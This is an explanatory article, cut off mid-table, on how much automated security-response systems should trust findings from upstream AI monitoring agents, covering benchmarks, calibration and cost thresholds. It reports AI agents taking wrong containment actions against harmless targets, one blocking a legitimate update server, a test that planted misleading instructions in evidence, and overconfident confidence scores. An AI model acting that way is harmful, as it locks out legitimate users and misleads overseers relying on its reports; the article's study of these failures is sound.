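# How far automated security responses should rely on the findings of upstream monitoring agents

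## From a security finding to a locked account

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's networks and responds to attacks, together with the systems it uses. Much of its work begins with alerts, which are automatic notices that something in the logs matches a suspicious pattern. Large organizations generate more alerts than their analysts can examine closely, so SOCs have begun to give some of the work to software agents. These programs, often built on large language models, can search security data and sometimes carry out a response. An upstream agent examines the data and reports a finding, which is a conclusion such as "this account is compromised" together with any accompanying evidence. A downstream agent, which may be a much simpler program, receives the finding and decides on or carries out a response.

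An automated response can lock an account within seconds of a finding of that kind. This stops an intruder before they do much harm if the finding is right, but keeps an employee on a business trip from working if it is wrong. How far the downstream agent should rely on the finding depends on what happened to the evidence on its way to that agent.

### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose someone signs in to a marketing employee's account from Romania and then opens confidential files about mergers and acquisitions. Expel, a company that monitors security for other firms, illustrates its service with a case like this.

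The identity provider, the service that checks passwords and grants access to applications, logs the sign-in. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs. Their records suggest that such a log entry can include the username, the network address with its city and country, the internet provider, the operating system, and a flag if the account has never signed in this way before.

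A detection rule then tests the record. One common rule looks for impossible travel, meaning two sign-ins by the same account from places too far apart for the time between them. A match produces an alert in the SIEM (security information and event management system), where the SOC collects and searches its logs. In Expel's case, two alerts concern the same user, and the software joins them into one incident.

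The next step is triage, the decision whether to close an alert or to investigate or act further. Wei and colleagues' system, CORTEX, splits this work among several agents. One matches the alert to an investigation procedure, such as those for credential changes or geographically impossible sign-ins. Others query company systems through a fixed set of tools, which fetch the user's record, search past behavior or run a structured query over the logs. A final agent combines the results into a verdict. The sign-in procedure escalates if the two locations are more than 500 miles apart and nobody could have made the trip in time. If any procedure escalates, CORTEX classifies the whole alert as actionable. Otherwise it files the alert as suspicious but expected behavior, a flaw in the rule, a data error, or a case with too little evidence. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert.

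In Expel's version, a human analyst does the triage. The analyst checks whether the employee is on a travel list, whether someone in marketing normally opens such files, and whether the IP address belongs to a commercial VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Each answer comes from a different system, and any of those systems may be out of date.

After triage, the finding goes to the downstream agent as a message. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) gives a sample request to isolate a machine from the network. It contains the action, the target, a justification of a few words, a risk level, a pointer to the supporting log entry, a confidence of 0.95 and a command for undoing the action. A request about the marketing account would look much the same. Unless the downstream agent follows the pointer back to the log, those fields are the only information it has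 about the case.

The response decision can be a simple lookup. Expel's customers write their rules in advance, and the customer in its example has pre-approved disabling any standard user account after a high-confidence finding of an active compromise. Two short requests to the identity provider then lock the account. Attic Security's *Disable Account*, the documentation for a commercial response tool, describes them for Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. The tool sets the field "accountEnabled" to false, reads the record back to confirm the change, and then asks the service to revoke the user's sessions. Entra ID checks that the tool has permission to make these requests, but it cannot check whether the employee was in Romania.

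### From playbooks to agents

Addington divides the history of automated response into scripts in the 2000s, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) playbooks from about 2015 to 2023, and agents since 2024. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that an engineer lays out in advance. For example, when a particular alert arrives, a playbook might look up the user, check the address against a list, and disable the account if the address is there. Because the same input always leads to the same steps, a playbook is easy to test but brittle when an attack departs from the expected path.

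An agent chooses its next search based on what the last one returned. It might look for a travel booking, even if no playbook includes that step, and so avoid locking the employee out. But it can choose different steps from run to run, and it can state things that are untrue. In one of Addington's examples, an agent wrongly concludes that the address of a legitimate Microsoft update server is malicious and blocks it, which stops security patches for a whole company.

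Vendors differ in how much of the process from finding to locked account they give to agents. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* leaves the fastest actions to fixed controls. In its example of a credential theft, these controls lock the account and isolate the device within seconds, without waiting for the findings of an AI agent that starts to investigate across identity, email and cloud data. Microsoft expects agents to contain compromised identities themselves at a later stage, with people supervising, and it reports that agents already automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in its own live environments. A reference design from Google Cloud has agents look up alerts and enrich them with threat intelligence, and includes a step for human approval.

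### Where findings change hands in a telecom network

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system in which a finding passes through several agents before the system acts on it. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange Innovation, wrote the article in July 2026. The system protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network, so it acts on network equipment more than on user accounts, but it involves the same kind of handoffs.

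A statistical model first scores how unusual each sample of network data is and drops the routine ones. The triage agent takes the rest. It asks a context agent about the affected equipment and its recent history, and works out whether the pattern is new. It then sends two tasks in parallel, one to an agent that writes detection rules and the other to a response agent. A reviewer agent rules on what they both propose.

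The response agent is asked to propose a containment action "assuming this signaling pattern is malicious". The task takes malice as given, but triage has established only that the pattern is unusual and unfamiliar, and a software upgrade can also produce unfamiliar traffic. According to the article's list of roles, the response agent works on confirmed threats, yet in the example flow no step between triage and response confirms one.

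The reviewer calls a separate policy engine, which applies fixed, version-controlled rules, instead of relying on a language model to judge whether an action is safe. In the sample policy InfoQ published, a containment runs automatically only if it could affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic, has a confidence score of at least 0.9, is reversible, and does not touch equipment on a sensitive list. Other proposals are either rejected or sent to a human analyst with the agents' reasoning attached. The response agent supplies both the traffic estimate and the confidence score, which expresses its confidence that its own proposal is correct. An agent told to assume an attack could therefore give a high score to a sensible containment of an attack that never happened. None of the policy's inputs records how likely it is that the attack is real.

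The full system may do better than the sample. In CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026), Berroubache describes what appears to be the same platform, with a threat-analyst agent that first classifies each case against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. Cases involving identity stores, the systems that hold user accounts, always go to a person, so our marketing employee's account would presumably wait for an analyst. The CNCF article also calls the platform "in active development with a rollout underway", whereas InfoQ presents it as a production system. InfoQ reports that detection and response times were each about 40% lower than under the operator's previous architecture, and that the agents generated more than eighty detection rules. These are internal measurements and do not include a count of mistaken containments.

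### What each response does to an account

After a sign-in, the identity provider issues tokens, small pieces of data that stand in for the password. An access token gives access to an application and, in Entra ID, lasts an hour by default. A refresh token obtains new access tokens without another sign-in. An attacker may hold the password, the tokens or both, and responses differ in which of these they stop the attacker from using.

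The mildest response is an extra sign-in check, such as a code from the user's phone. It stops an attacker who has only the password and delays the real user by a few seconds. It does little against someone who stole tokens after a completed sign-in or who has registered their own phone on the account.

Session revocation cancels the refresh tokens, so both the user and the attacker have to sign in again, which an attacker with a stolen password can do easily. Revocation also doesn't end access immediately, because Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and remain valid until they expire, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation feature closes this gap in applications that support it. Some applications also issue their own session cookies, which Entra ID cannot cancel directly.

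A forced password reset makes the stolen password useless. Attic Security's *Reset Password and Revoke Sessions* describes a tool that sets a random password, shows it to nobody and revokes all sessions in the same action. The real user is then locked out until they reset the password themselves or reach the help desk. CISA's *Reset User Account Passwords* (2025) warns that remote staff may be unable to work in the meantime, and that a mass reset can overwhelm the help desk. An attacker who controls a registered second factor can also complete the self-service reset and choose the new password, so Attic Security advises checking for unfamiliar authentication methods before restoring access.

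Disabling the account blocks new tokens for every application tied to the identity provider, whatever credentials the attacker holds. Tokens already issued can still work until they expire. The real user loses the same access and may also stop receiving mail. Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* says that a suspended account keeps its data but new email and calendar invitations are blocked.

The last response is to replace service credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other programs. Replacing a credential shuts out an attacker who has copied it, but also every legitimate program that has not yet received the new one. CISA's *Reset Service Account Passwords* (2025) lists crashed processes and failed scheduled tasks among the risks. CISA's *Remove Adversary Certificates and Rotate Secrets for Applications and Service Principals* (2025) tells responders to assess the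 business impact before removing any credential.

*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how deleting credentials caused an outage even without an attack. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, were replacing the credentials that its R2 storage service uses to reach the underlying storage. They left one parameter out of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the service. At 20:37 UTC they deleted the old ones. The deletion took time to spread, so the effects appeared only at 21:38. For the next 67 minutes, every write to R2 failed, as did about 35% of reads. An automated check just after the deletion could have found nothing wrong. Cloudflare now requires engineers to confirm from the logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one.

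Deleting the access key was the irreversible step. According to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*, an administrator can reactivate a deactivated key, but nobody can recover a deleted one.

| Response | How to undo it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sign-in check | The user passes the check | Little or nothing |
| Session revocation | Old sessions are gone; the user signs in again | Interrupted work |
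| Forced password reset | The old password is gone; the user or help desk sets a new one | Hours of lost access, help-desk work |
| Account disablement | An administrator re-enables the account | Missed mail and invitations, lost working time |
| Service credential rotation | Reactivate the old credential, unless someone has deleted it | Failed jobs and outages in dependent services |

Some severe responses are easier to reverse than milder ones. Disabling an account removes the most access, but an administrator can reverse it by changing one setting. A password reset seems milder but is permanent.

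### False alarms and missed attacks

A finding can be wrong by reporting an attack where there is none (a false positive) or by missing a real one (a false negative). The invented counts below show how an upstream agent might classify 10,000 alerts, 100 of which come from real attacks.

| | Real attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports an attack | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Agent reports no attack | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
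| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent reports, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of reported attacks that are real, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The base rate is the share of all examined alerts that are real attacks, here 1%. This agent wrongly flags only 5% of harmless alerts, but harmless alerts are so common that most of its reports are false. A downstream program that disabled an account on every report would lock out more than five legitimate users for each real victim.

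The base rate depends on the detection rules that feed the agent, and estimates of it vary widely. Wei and colleagues cite research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false positives, and industry reports of 40 to 45%. The table matches the first estimate. If only 45% of alerts were false, the same agent, with the same recall and the same 5% of harmless alerts wrongly flagged, would reach a precision of about 96%. An accuracy figure from one company's alerts is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the same agent at another. Design choices also affect the balance between recall and precision. CORTEX treats a whole alert as actionable after a single escalation, which favors recall but gives up some precision.

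A downstream agent that acts on a false finding locks out a legitimate user or stops a service, while one that delays on a true finding leaves the attacker free to copy files, register a second factor or move on to other accounts. Microsoft says that its fixed controls disrupt attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average, while the usual sequence of containment and investigation often takes hours. Even if triage takes two and a half minutes and session revocation follows immediately, a stolen access token may keep working for most of another hour, until it expires. Any wait for approval adds to that time.

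A check between the finding and the response can stop a lockout based on a false positive. It cannot catch a real attack if the upstream agent has closed the alert, because the check then receives no finding to examine.

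## How often AI monitoring agents are right

The hypothetical agent in the table above missed 10% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless alerts. Researchers have measured both kinds of error rate for real agents. A single accuracy figure combines wrongful lockouts with missed attacks, and where attacks are rare, an agent that dismissed every alert would score very well.

### Five agents on the same alerts

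*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that resembles the work of a junior analyst. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a live SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts on both attacks and routine activity. The agent received one alert at a time with no further evidence. It had to search the logs with a fixed set of tools, then either escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks.

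The test compared five common ways of organizing an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides. ReAct chooses each search based on the previous result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine criticizes and revises its own verdict, and Chain-of-Verification writes and answers checking questions before giving its final verdict. The counts below are calculated from the rates Tsegai and colleagues report.

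| Approach | Attacks dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 (0.1%) | 99% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 (1.5%) | 88% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 (0.3%) | 97% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 (6.4%) | 63% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 (6.8%) | 49% |

Direct-Prompt did best, with an F1 score of 0.744. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it falls when either is low. Direct-Prompt's recall was low because it dismissed two in every five attacks. When it did report an attack, it was right 134 times out of 135, which would make it a safe trigger for a lockout if that rate held elsewhere. Extra computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and had the worst F1, partly because when it reviewed its own verdicts,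 it changed more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Searches that return nothing

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches were empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. On harmless alerts, empty searches changed the dismissal rate by less than three percentage points.

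An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing. Suppose an agent investigates the Romanian sign-in by searching for file activity in the ten minutes before the alert. If the intruder opened the merger files after the alert, the search returns nothing, and the agent may report that the account looks normal.

The agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, counting each approach's verdicts separately. Of those alerts, 211 (18%) came from attacks, the same share as in the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

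Empty searches correlate with missed attacks but may not have caused them, since some attacks may be hard both to search for and to judge. But two other results suggest that searching was a large part of the problem. Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts where both found records, 85 and 79 respectively. Of all 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches, so the tools could reach enough evidence for most of them.

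### How far the ALERT-BENCH rates carry over

All the alerts come from one scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a web server for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress. Only two involve an attacker gaining higher privileges. Successful mail logins account for 433 of the harmless alerts and none of the attack alerts. The sample therefore tests whether an agent leaves ordinary sign-ins alone, but gives little evidence of whether it recognizes malicious ones.

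The detection rules also separate attacks from harmless alerts almost perfectly. Two rules for web server errors produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, beating every agent in the table. It would do much worse on a network where broken links set off the same rules. The agents did not know how the sample was composed, so their searches and mistakes are still informative, but their error rates are poor predictors of error rates at another company.

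CORTEX, whose test cases include credential changes and suspicious sign-ins, comes closer to the marketing account. Wei and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools and 0.61 for one without tools. They report false-positive rates of 14.2%, 24.9% and 29.8%, respectively.

It is unclear what CORTEX's 14.2% rate measures. Wei and colleagues compute it on the alerts that a system labeled as needing no action, where an error would normally be a missed attack, and they give no separate figure for recall. If the rate is the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX flagged, it is too high for automatic lockouts when attacks are rare. With attacks making up 1% of alerts, even an agent that caught all of them would be right in only about 7% of its findings.

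*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tested four smaller models and allowed a third verdict, "uncertain". Each model investigated a vague alert about a web server 100 times using half an hour of logs from a period with an attack, and 100 times using half an hour of logs from a quiet period.

| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Quiet logs: malicious / benign / uncertain |
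|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |

Only 2 of the 400 investigations of quiet logs ended in a false report of an attack. Here too, the models needed to search the logs to recognize the attack. When they had only the alert and a short overview of the logs, none of them recognized it in any of 400 runs.

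A hundred runs on the same logs show how consistent a model is, but they cover only one attack and one quiet half hour. The effect of GPT-5-mini's "uncertain" findings depends on how the downstream agent handles them. If it takes no action, nobody is wrongly locked out. If it sends them to an analyst, the analyst still has to review every harmless alert.

### Tests of newer models

Models newer than GPT-4.1 make few errors when given the relevant evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, paired each of 135 network alerts with a recording of the traffic behind it. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attacks and flagged none of the 80 harmless alerts as attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1 attack and flagged 7 harmless alerts, while the small GPT-4o-mini missed 8 and flagged 34. The sample of harmless alerts is small, so a model with a true false-alarm rate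 of 3.7% would still flag none of the 80 about one time in twenty.

An agent in a security operations center (SOC) usually has to find the evidence itself. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested this in *Beyond Success Rate* with 31 questions from a public training exercise, in which the agent searches the logs of a company hit by a web defacement and a ransomware attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.8% correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 96.8% and Claude Fable 5 95.7%. However, the agents received a hint after each wrong attempt and, for most questions, the results of earlier ones.

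The exercise dates from 2017, so some models may have learned the answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues tested this by removing the logs and all other tools. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol still earned about half the points. Fable 5 earned only 15% without tools, against 88% with them, which is better evidence of skill at searching. Every question assumes that an attack took place, so these scores don't measure the false-positive rate.

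The scores were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.6 runs in late July, after OpenAI had verified their account, GPT-5.6 Terra's score fell from 92% of the points to 78%. They could not determine why. If a company measures its upstream agent once and relies on that score for a year, the system may have changed by the end of the year.

Current models are much weaker at judging how far an attack has got. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 216 excerpts from the logs of simulated attacks. The models had to decide whether each excerpt showed preparation, execution or a result, or had too little evidence to tell. The four answers were equally common, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 44%, and some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. For the marketing account, a model would have to tell whether someone had only tried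 a password or had compromised the account and used the password to read files.

An agent can also detect a real attack and then act against the wrong target. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated incidents in which an attacker phishes a user, signs in with the stolen credentials and moves through the network. The agent could isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts. Four models each handled 40 incidents. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them, DeepSeek 3.2 in 65%, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. At best, the agent had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before about half of its actions.

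These are percentages of incidents with at least one wrong action, so they are not comparable with the share of harmless alerts flagged. Barnes also planted misleading instructions in the evidence and listed every containment tool in the prompt, both of which may have encouraged the models to act. Even so, all four models might have looked reliable in a test that scored only the verdict "attack" or "no attack", because such a test would not detect this kind of error.

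### The same agent where attacks are rare

The effect of the base rate on precision, which the invented counts illustrated, follows a simple formula. If an agent catches a share r of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless alerts, and attacks make up a share b of all alerts, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Tsegai and colleagues also built AIDA, a system in which separate agents challenge and judge each verdict before it becomes final. AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attacks among the 1,247 alerts (96.9%) and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (about 1.2%). The next table applies those two rates to 100,000 alerts at different base rates.

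| Share of alerts that are attacks | True findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (as in ALERT-BENCH) | 17,442 | 963 | 95% |
| 1% | 969 | 1,162 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,173 | 8% |

The agent makes about the same number of false findings in each row, but the number of true findings changes. At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that disabled an account after every finding would be wrong about twelve times for each time it was right.

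In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that when attacks are rare, an intrusion detector's false-alarm rate limits its value far more than the share of attacks it catches does. In the last row, raising recall from 96.9% to 100% would add three true findings. To reach 90% precision, the agent could wrongly flag at most about one harmless alert in 9,300.

A test with 1,022 harmless alerts is too small to show whether an agent meets that standard. Direct-Prompt made one false alarm in that sample. Its measured rates give a precision of 38% at a base rate of 0.1%, but one error is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate from. The true false-alarm rate could be five times higher, which would lower precision to about 10%, or it could be much lower.

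The 0.1% is an assumption for this example. Tsegai and colleagues cite research on SOCs that handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. They also tested AIDA on a second scenario, where attacks made up 6% of 337 alerts. Its precision was 90% (19 of 21 findings were correct), a little lower than before.

Base rates also differ between kinds of alert within a single company. A rule that fires on every sign-in from a new country mostly catches travelers. One that also requires a new device and an unusual download fires less often, and a larger share of its alerts should be real. An automatic response could be justified for one rule and not the other, even if the same upstream agent applies both, so companies need to measure the agent's precision separately for each kind of alert.

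### What a confidence of 0.95 means

One of the ALERT-BENCH alerts was about a user who signed in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. AIDA's investigating agent called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The sign-ins were harmless, and another agent overturned the finding because it found no evidence of an attack in the logs. A downstream agent that received only the first verdict and its confidence score would have appeared justified in locking the account.

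A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often findings with that score are right, so that 95 of every 100 findings scored 0.95 are real. A language model's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. When an agent states its confidence, the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its answer. Some systems instead use the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer, which may also be miscalibrated.

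To check calibration, a SOC needs a set of past findings whose true outcome it knows. It groups them by stated confidence and works out how many in each group were right. A reliability curve plots that share against the average stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent has produced 200 findings:

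| Average stated confidence | Findings | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, weighted by the number of findings in each group:

ECE = Σ (findings in group / all findings) × |share correct − average confidence|.

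The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.275, so the stated confidence is off by 27.5 percentage points on average. Perfect calibration would give zero. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 but is right 20% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.8. Because ECE ignores the direction of the error, the paper also reports the signed difference between average confidence and the share correct, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

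In the example, findings scored 0.95 are still right more often than findings scored 0.65, so an analyst could use the scores to decide which cases to open first. A rule that locks accounts above 0.9 also needs the scores to match how often findings are right, and in this example it would lock out 40 legitimate users. Language models' confidence scores are often well ordered but poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several open models on general question-answering and classification tasks and found that their confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error.

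Evidence on security tasks is thinner and mixed. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 reports about attackers and their methods, and found the models overconfident and inconsistent. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed on security benchmarks, with a calibration error of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But those models were given other agents' results, which is far more help than an agent gets when it assesses an unfamiliar sign-in. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence grew as tasks got harder. If the same holds in a SOC, confidence scores will be least reliable on the ambiguous cases where a downstream agent most needs them. Tsegai and colleagues and Eilertsen and colleagues had their agents state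 their confidence, but neither group reports how well calibrated it was.

Even a calibrated confidence score may not give the probability that matters for the response. In a sample output from Eilertsen and colleagues, the agent gives the verdict "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9, citing 286 failed sign-ins for one user, and recommends an immediate password reset. Failed sign-ins are good evidence that someone is guessing passwords, but they do not show that anyone got in, so the 0.9 should not be read as a 90% probability that the account is compromised.

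A SOC can correct an agent's confidence scores after the agent produces them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods. The simplest, histogram binning, groups past findings by score and replaces each new score with the share of findings in its group that were right, so a 0.95 from the agent in the example would become 0.60. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve from scores to outcomes, which requires fewer past cases in each group.

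The correction holds only while the agent and the mix of alerts stay the same. In ALERT-BENCH, 95% of AIDA's attack reports were right, so a confidence score of 0.95 on every report would have been almost perfectly calibrated. If only 0.1% of alerts were attacks and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, reports with that score would be right about 8% of the time.

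## When a finding is strong enough to act on

Even with corrected confidence scores, a downstream agent needs a cutoff for acting on a finding. A 30% chance that an intruder is using the marketing account may justify locking it, while a 75% chance may not justify disabling the account that runs payroll software. The right cutoff depends on how much harm the action prevents if the finding is true and how much it causes if the finding is false.

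### Weighing a lockout against a missed attack

Let p be the probability that the finding is true. B is the loss averted by acting now on a true finding, minus any disruption that even a correct lockout causes. C is the harm of acting on a false one. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when

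p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that stopping an intruder prevents a loss of 100 units. Wrongly locking out an ordinary user causes a loss of 10 units, mostly in working time, so a lockout is worthwhile if the probability of a real intrusion is above 10/110, or about 9%. Wrongly disabling a critical service account causes a loss of 500 units because the programs that depend on it stop, so the threshold is 500/600, or about 83%.

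AIDA's findings would justify disabling either account at the 95% precision it reached in ALERT-BENCH. At a base rate of 1%, its calculated precision falls to 45%, which would justify disabling only the ordinary user's account. At a base rate of 0.1%, it falls to 8%, which would justify disabling neither account.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. The example keeps B at 100 for both accounts, but an intruder with a critical service account can often do far more damage than one with a marketing login. If B also rose fiftyfold, the service account's threshold would fall to 9%. An account therefore needs a high threshold only if a mistaken outage would do a lot of harm compared with a breach.

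A fixed cutoff also implies a ratio between the harm a wrong action causes and the harm a correct one prevents. The telecom policy described earlier requires a confidence of at least 0.9 for automatic containment. If that score were the probability of an attack, the cutoff would be right only where a wrong containment causes nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents.

### Acting now or checking first

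The downstream agent can also ask a person or another program to check the finding before it acts. The delay reduces the benefit of a correct action by D, and the check itself costs v. The checker approves action on a share s of true findings and a share f of false ones. The expected value of checking first is

ps(B − D) − (1 − p)fC − v.

This is higher than the value of acting immediately when

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p[B − s(B − D)] + v.

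Checking findings before acting on them is worthwhile when the harm avoided by stopping false findings outweighs both the loss from delaying or rejecting true ones and the resources the check uses.

Suppose a finding has p = 0.8, a delay loss of 20 and a checking cost of 1, with s = 0.88 and f = 0.54 taken from research on human reviewers. For the ordinary user, the left side of the inequality is 0.92 and the right side is 24.68, so the agent should act immediately. For the service account, the left side rises to 46 while the right side stays the same, so checking is better than acting immediately. The inequality leaves out the option of doing nothing, which the next table includes.

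| Account | Act now | Check first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (C = 10) | 78.0 | 54.2 | 0 |
| Critical service account (C = 500) | −20.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

For the service account, checking is only slightly better than doing nothing, because this checker approves more than half of false findings. Its approval raises the probability of an attack from 80% to 86.7%, but the delay reduces the benefit of acting from 100 to 80 units, which raises the threshold for acting from 83.3% to 86.2%. If the delay reduced the benefit by 22 units instead of 20, doing nothing would be the best of the three options.

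A better checker is worth using in a much wider range of cases. The next table compares the same checker with a hypothetical one that approves 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones.

| Account | Checker | Do nothing below | Check first between | Act now above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | s = 0.88, f = 0.54 | 8% | 8% and 11% | 11% |
| Ordinary user | s = 0.95, f = 0.10 | 3% | 3% and 24% | 24% |
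| Critical service account | s = 0.88, f = 0.54 | 80% | 80% and 88% | 88% |
| Critical service account | s = 0.95, f = 0.10 | 40% | 40% and 95% | 95% |

An approval step therefore helps little unless the reviewer can tell true findings from false ones. For ordinary accounts, even a good reviewer helps only when the finding is fairly weak.

A milder response may be better than any of these options. Suppose the SOC could restrict the service account to the one server where it normally runs, which would avert 60 units of loss if the finding is true and cause 20 if it is false. At p = 0.8, this has an expected value of 44, far more than checking first. Disabling the account immediately would be better than restricting it only if p were above 92%.

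### Cost-sensitive intrusion response

Lee, Fan and colleagues argued in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002) that an intrusion detector should minimize total cost instead of catching as many attacks as possible. They gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. The higher response costs below are for attacks that use more complex techniques.

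| Result of the attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a machine | 100 | 40 or 60 |
| Access as an ordinary user from outside | 50 | 20 or 40 |
| Denial of service | 30 | 10 or 15 |
| Information from scanning the network | 2 | 5 or 7 |

They multiply both costs by the importance of the target, from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. Their decision module looks up the reported attack and responds if the attack's damage cost is at least as high as its response cost; otherwise it only logs the report. Because importance multiplies both costs, it cancels out of the decision, just as the threshold stays the same when B and C rise together.

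The module takes each report as true, so its rule has no p. But the paper's cost model also includes what the rule needs to account for false reports. Acting on one incurs the response cost R plus a penalty P for disrupting legitimate use. If an attack would do damage M and a share e of it happens before the response, then responding has the lower expected cost when

p > (R + P) / ((1 − e)M + P).

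For a guessed password, M is 50 and R is 20. Lee and colleagues suggest treating a wrongly blocked user like the victim of a denial-of-service attack, which gives a penalty of 30. The threshold is then 62.5% if the response prevents all the damage. It rises to 91% if half the damage has already happened, because a late response can prevent less.

The researchers tested the decision module on simulated attacks against a military network, recorded for a 1998 US government evaluation. Across six detection models, the total cost was between 27,105 and 28,255 units when the system responded to every reported attack, and between 24,646 and 25,776 when it used the module to weigh the costs first. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 units, while perfect detection with cost-sensitive responses would have cost 24,046.

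All of this saving came from not responding to scans, the only attacks in the table for which responding costs more than the damage. The model also treats each attack as a separate event, even when a scan, a stolen login and a takeover of the machine are steps in one intrusion. It therefore leaves out the later damage that stopping the intruder at the first step would prevent.

Lee and colleagues recommend that each organization set its own costs and revise them as its systems and policies change. They did not claim that their own numbers would apply elsewhere. They also recommend comparing the relative magnitudes of costs, citing risk research that found attempts to quantify every cost usually mislead because some harms have no sensible price.

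### One set of alerts under three cutoffs

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the threshold to the choice between escalating an alert to an investigation and closing it. They weighted a missed attack 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. They ran two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labeled network traffic.

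The paper compared three rules, each representing a different way of showing scores to an analyst. The default rule escalates anything with a raw score of at least 0.5. The strict rule requires 0.7 and represents an analyst who acts only on high confidence. The cost-based rule first calibrates the scores and then uses the 9% threshold. The last column below is a new calculation using the service account's cost ratio, in which a wrong action is weighted five times as heavily as a missed attack.

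| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost, miss = 10, false alarm = 1 | Cost, miss = 1, false alarm = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
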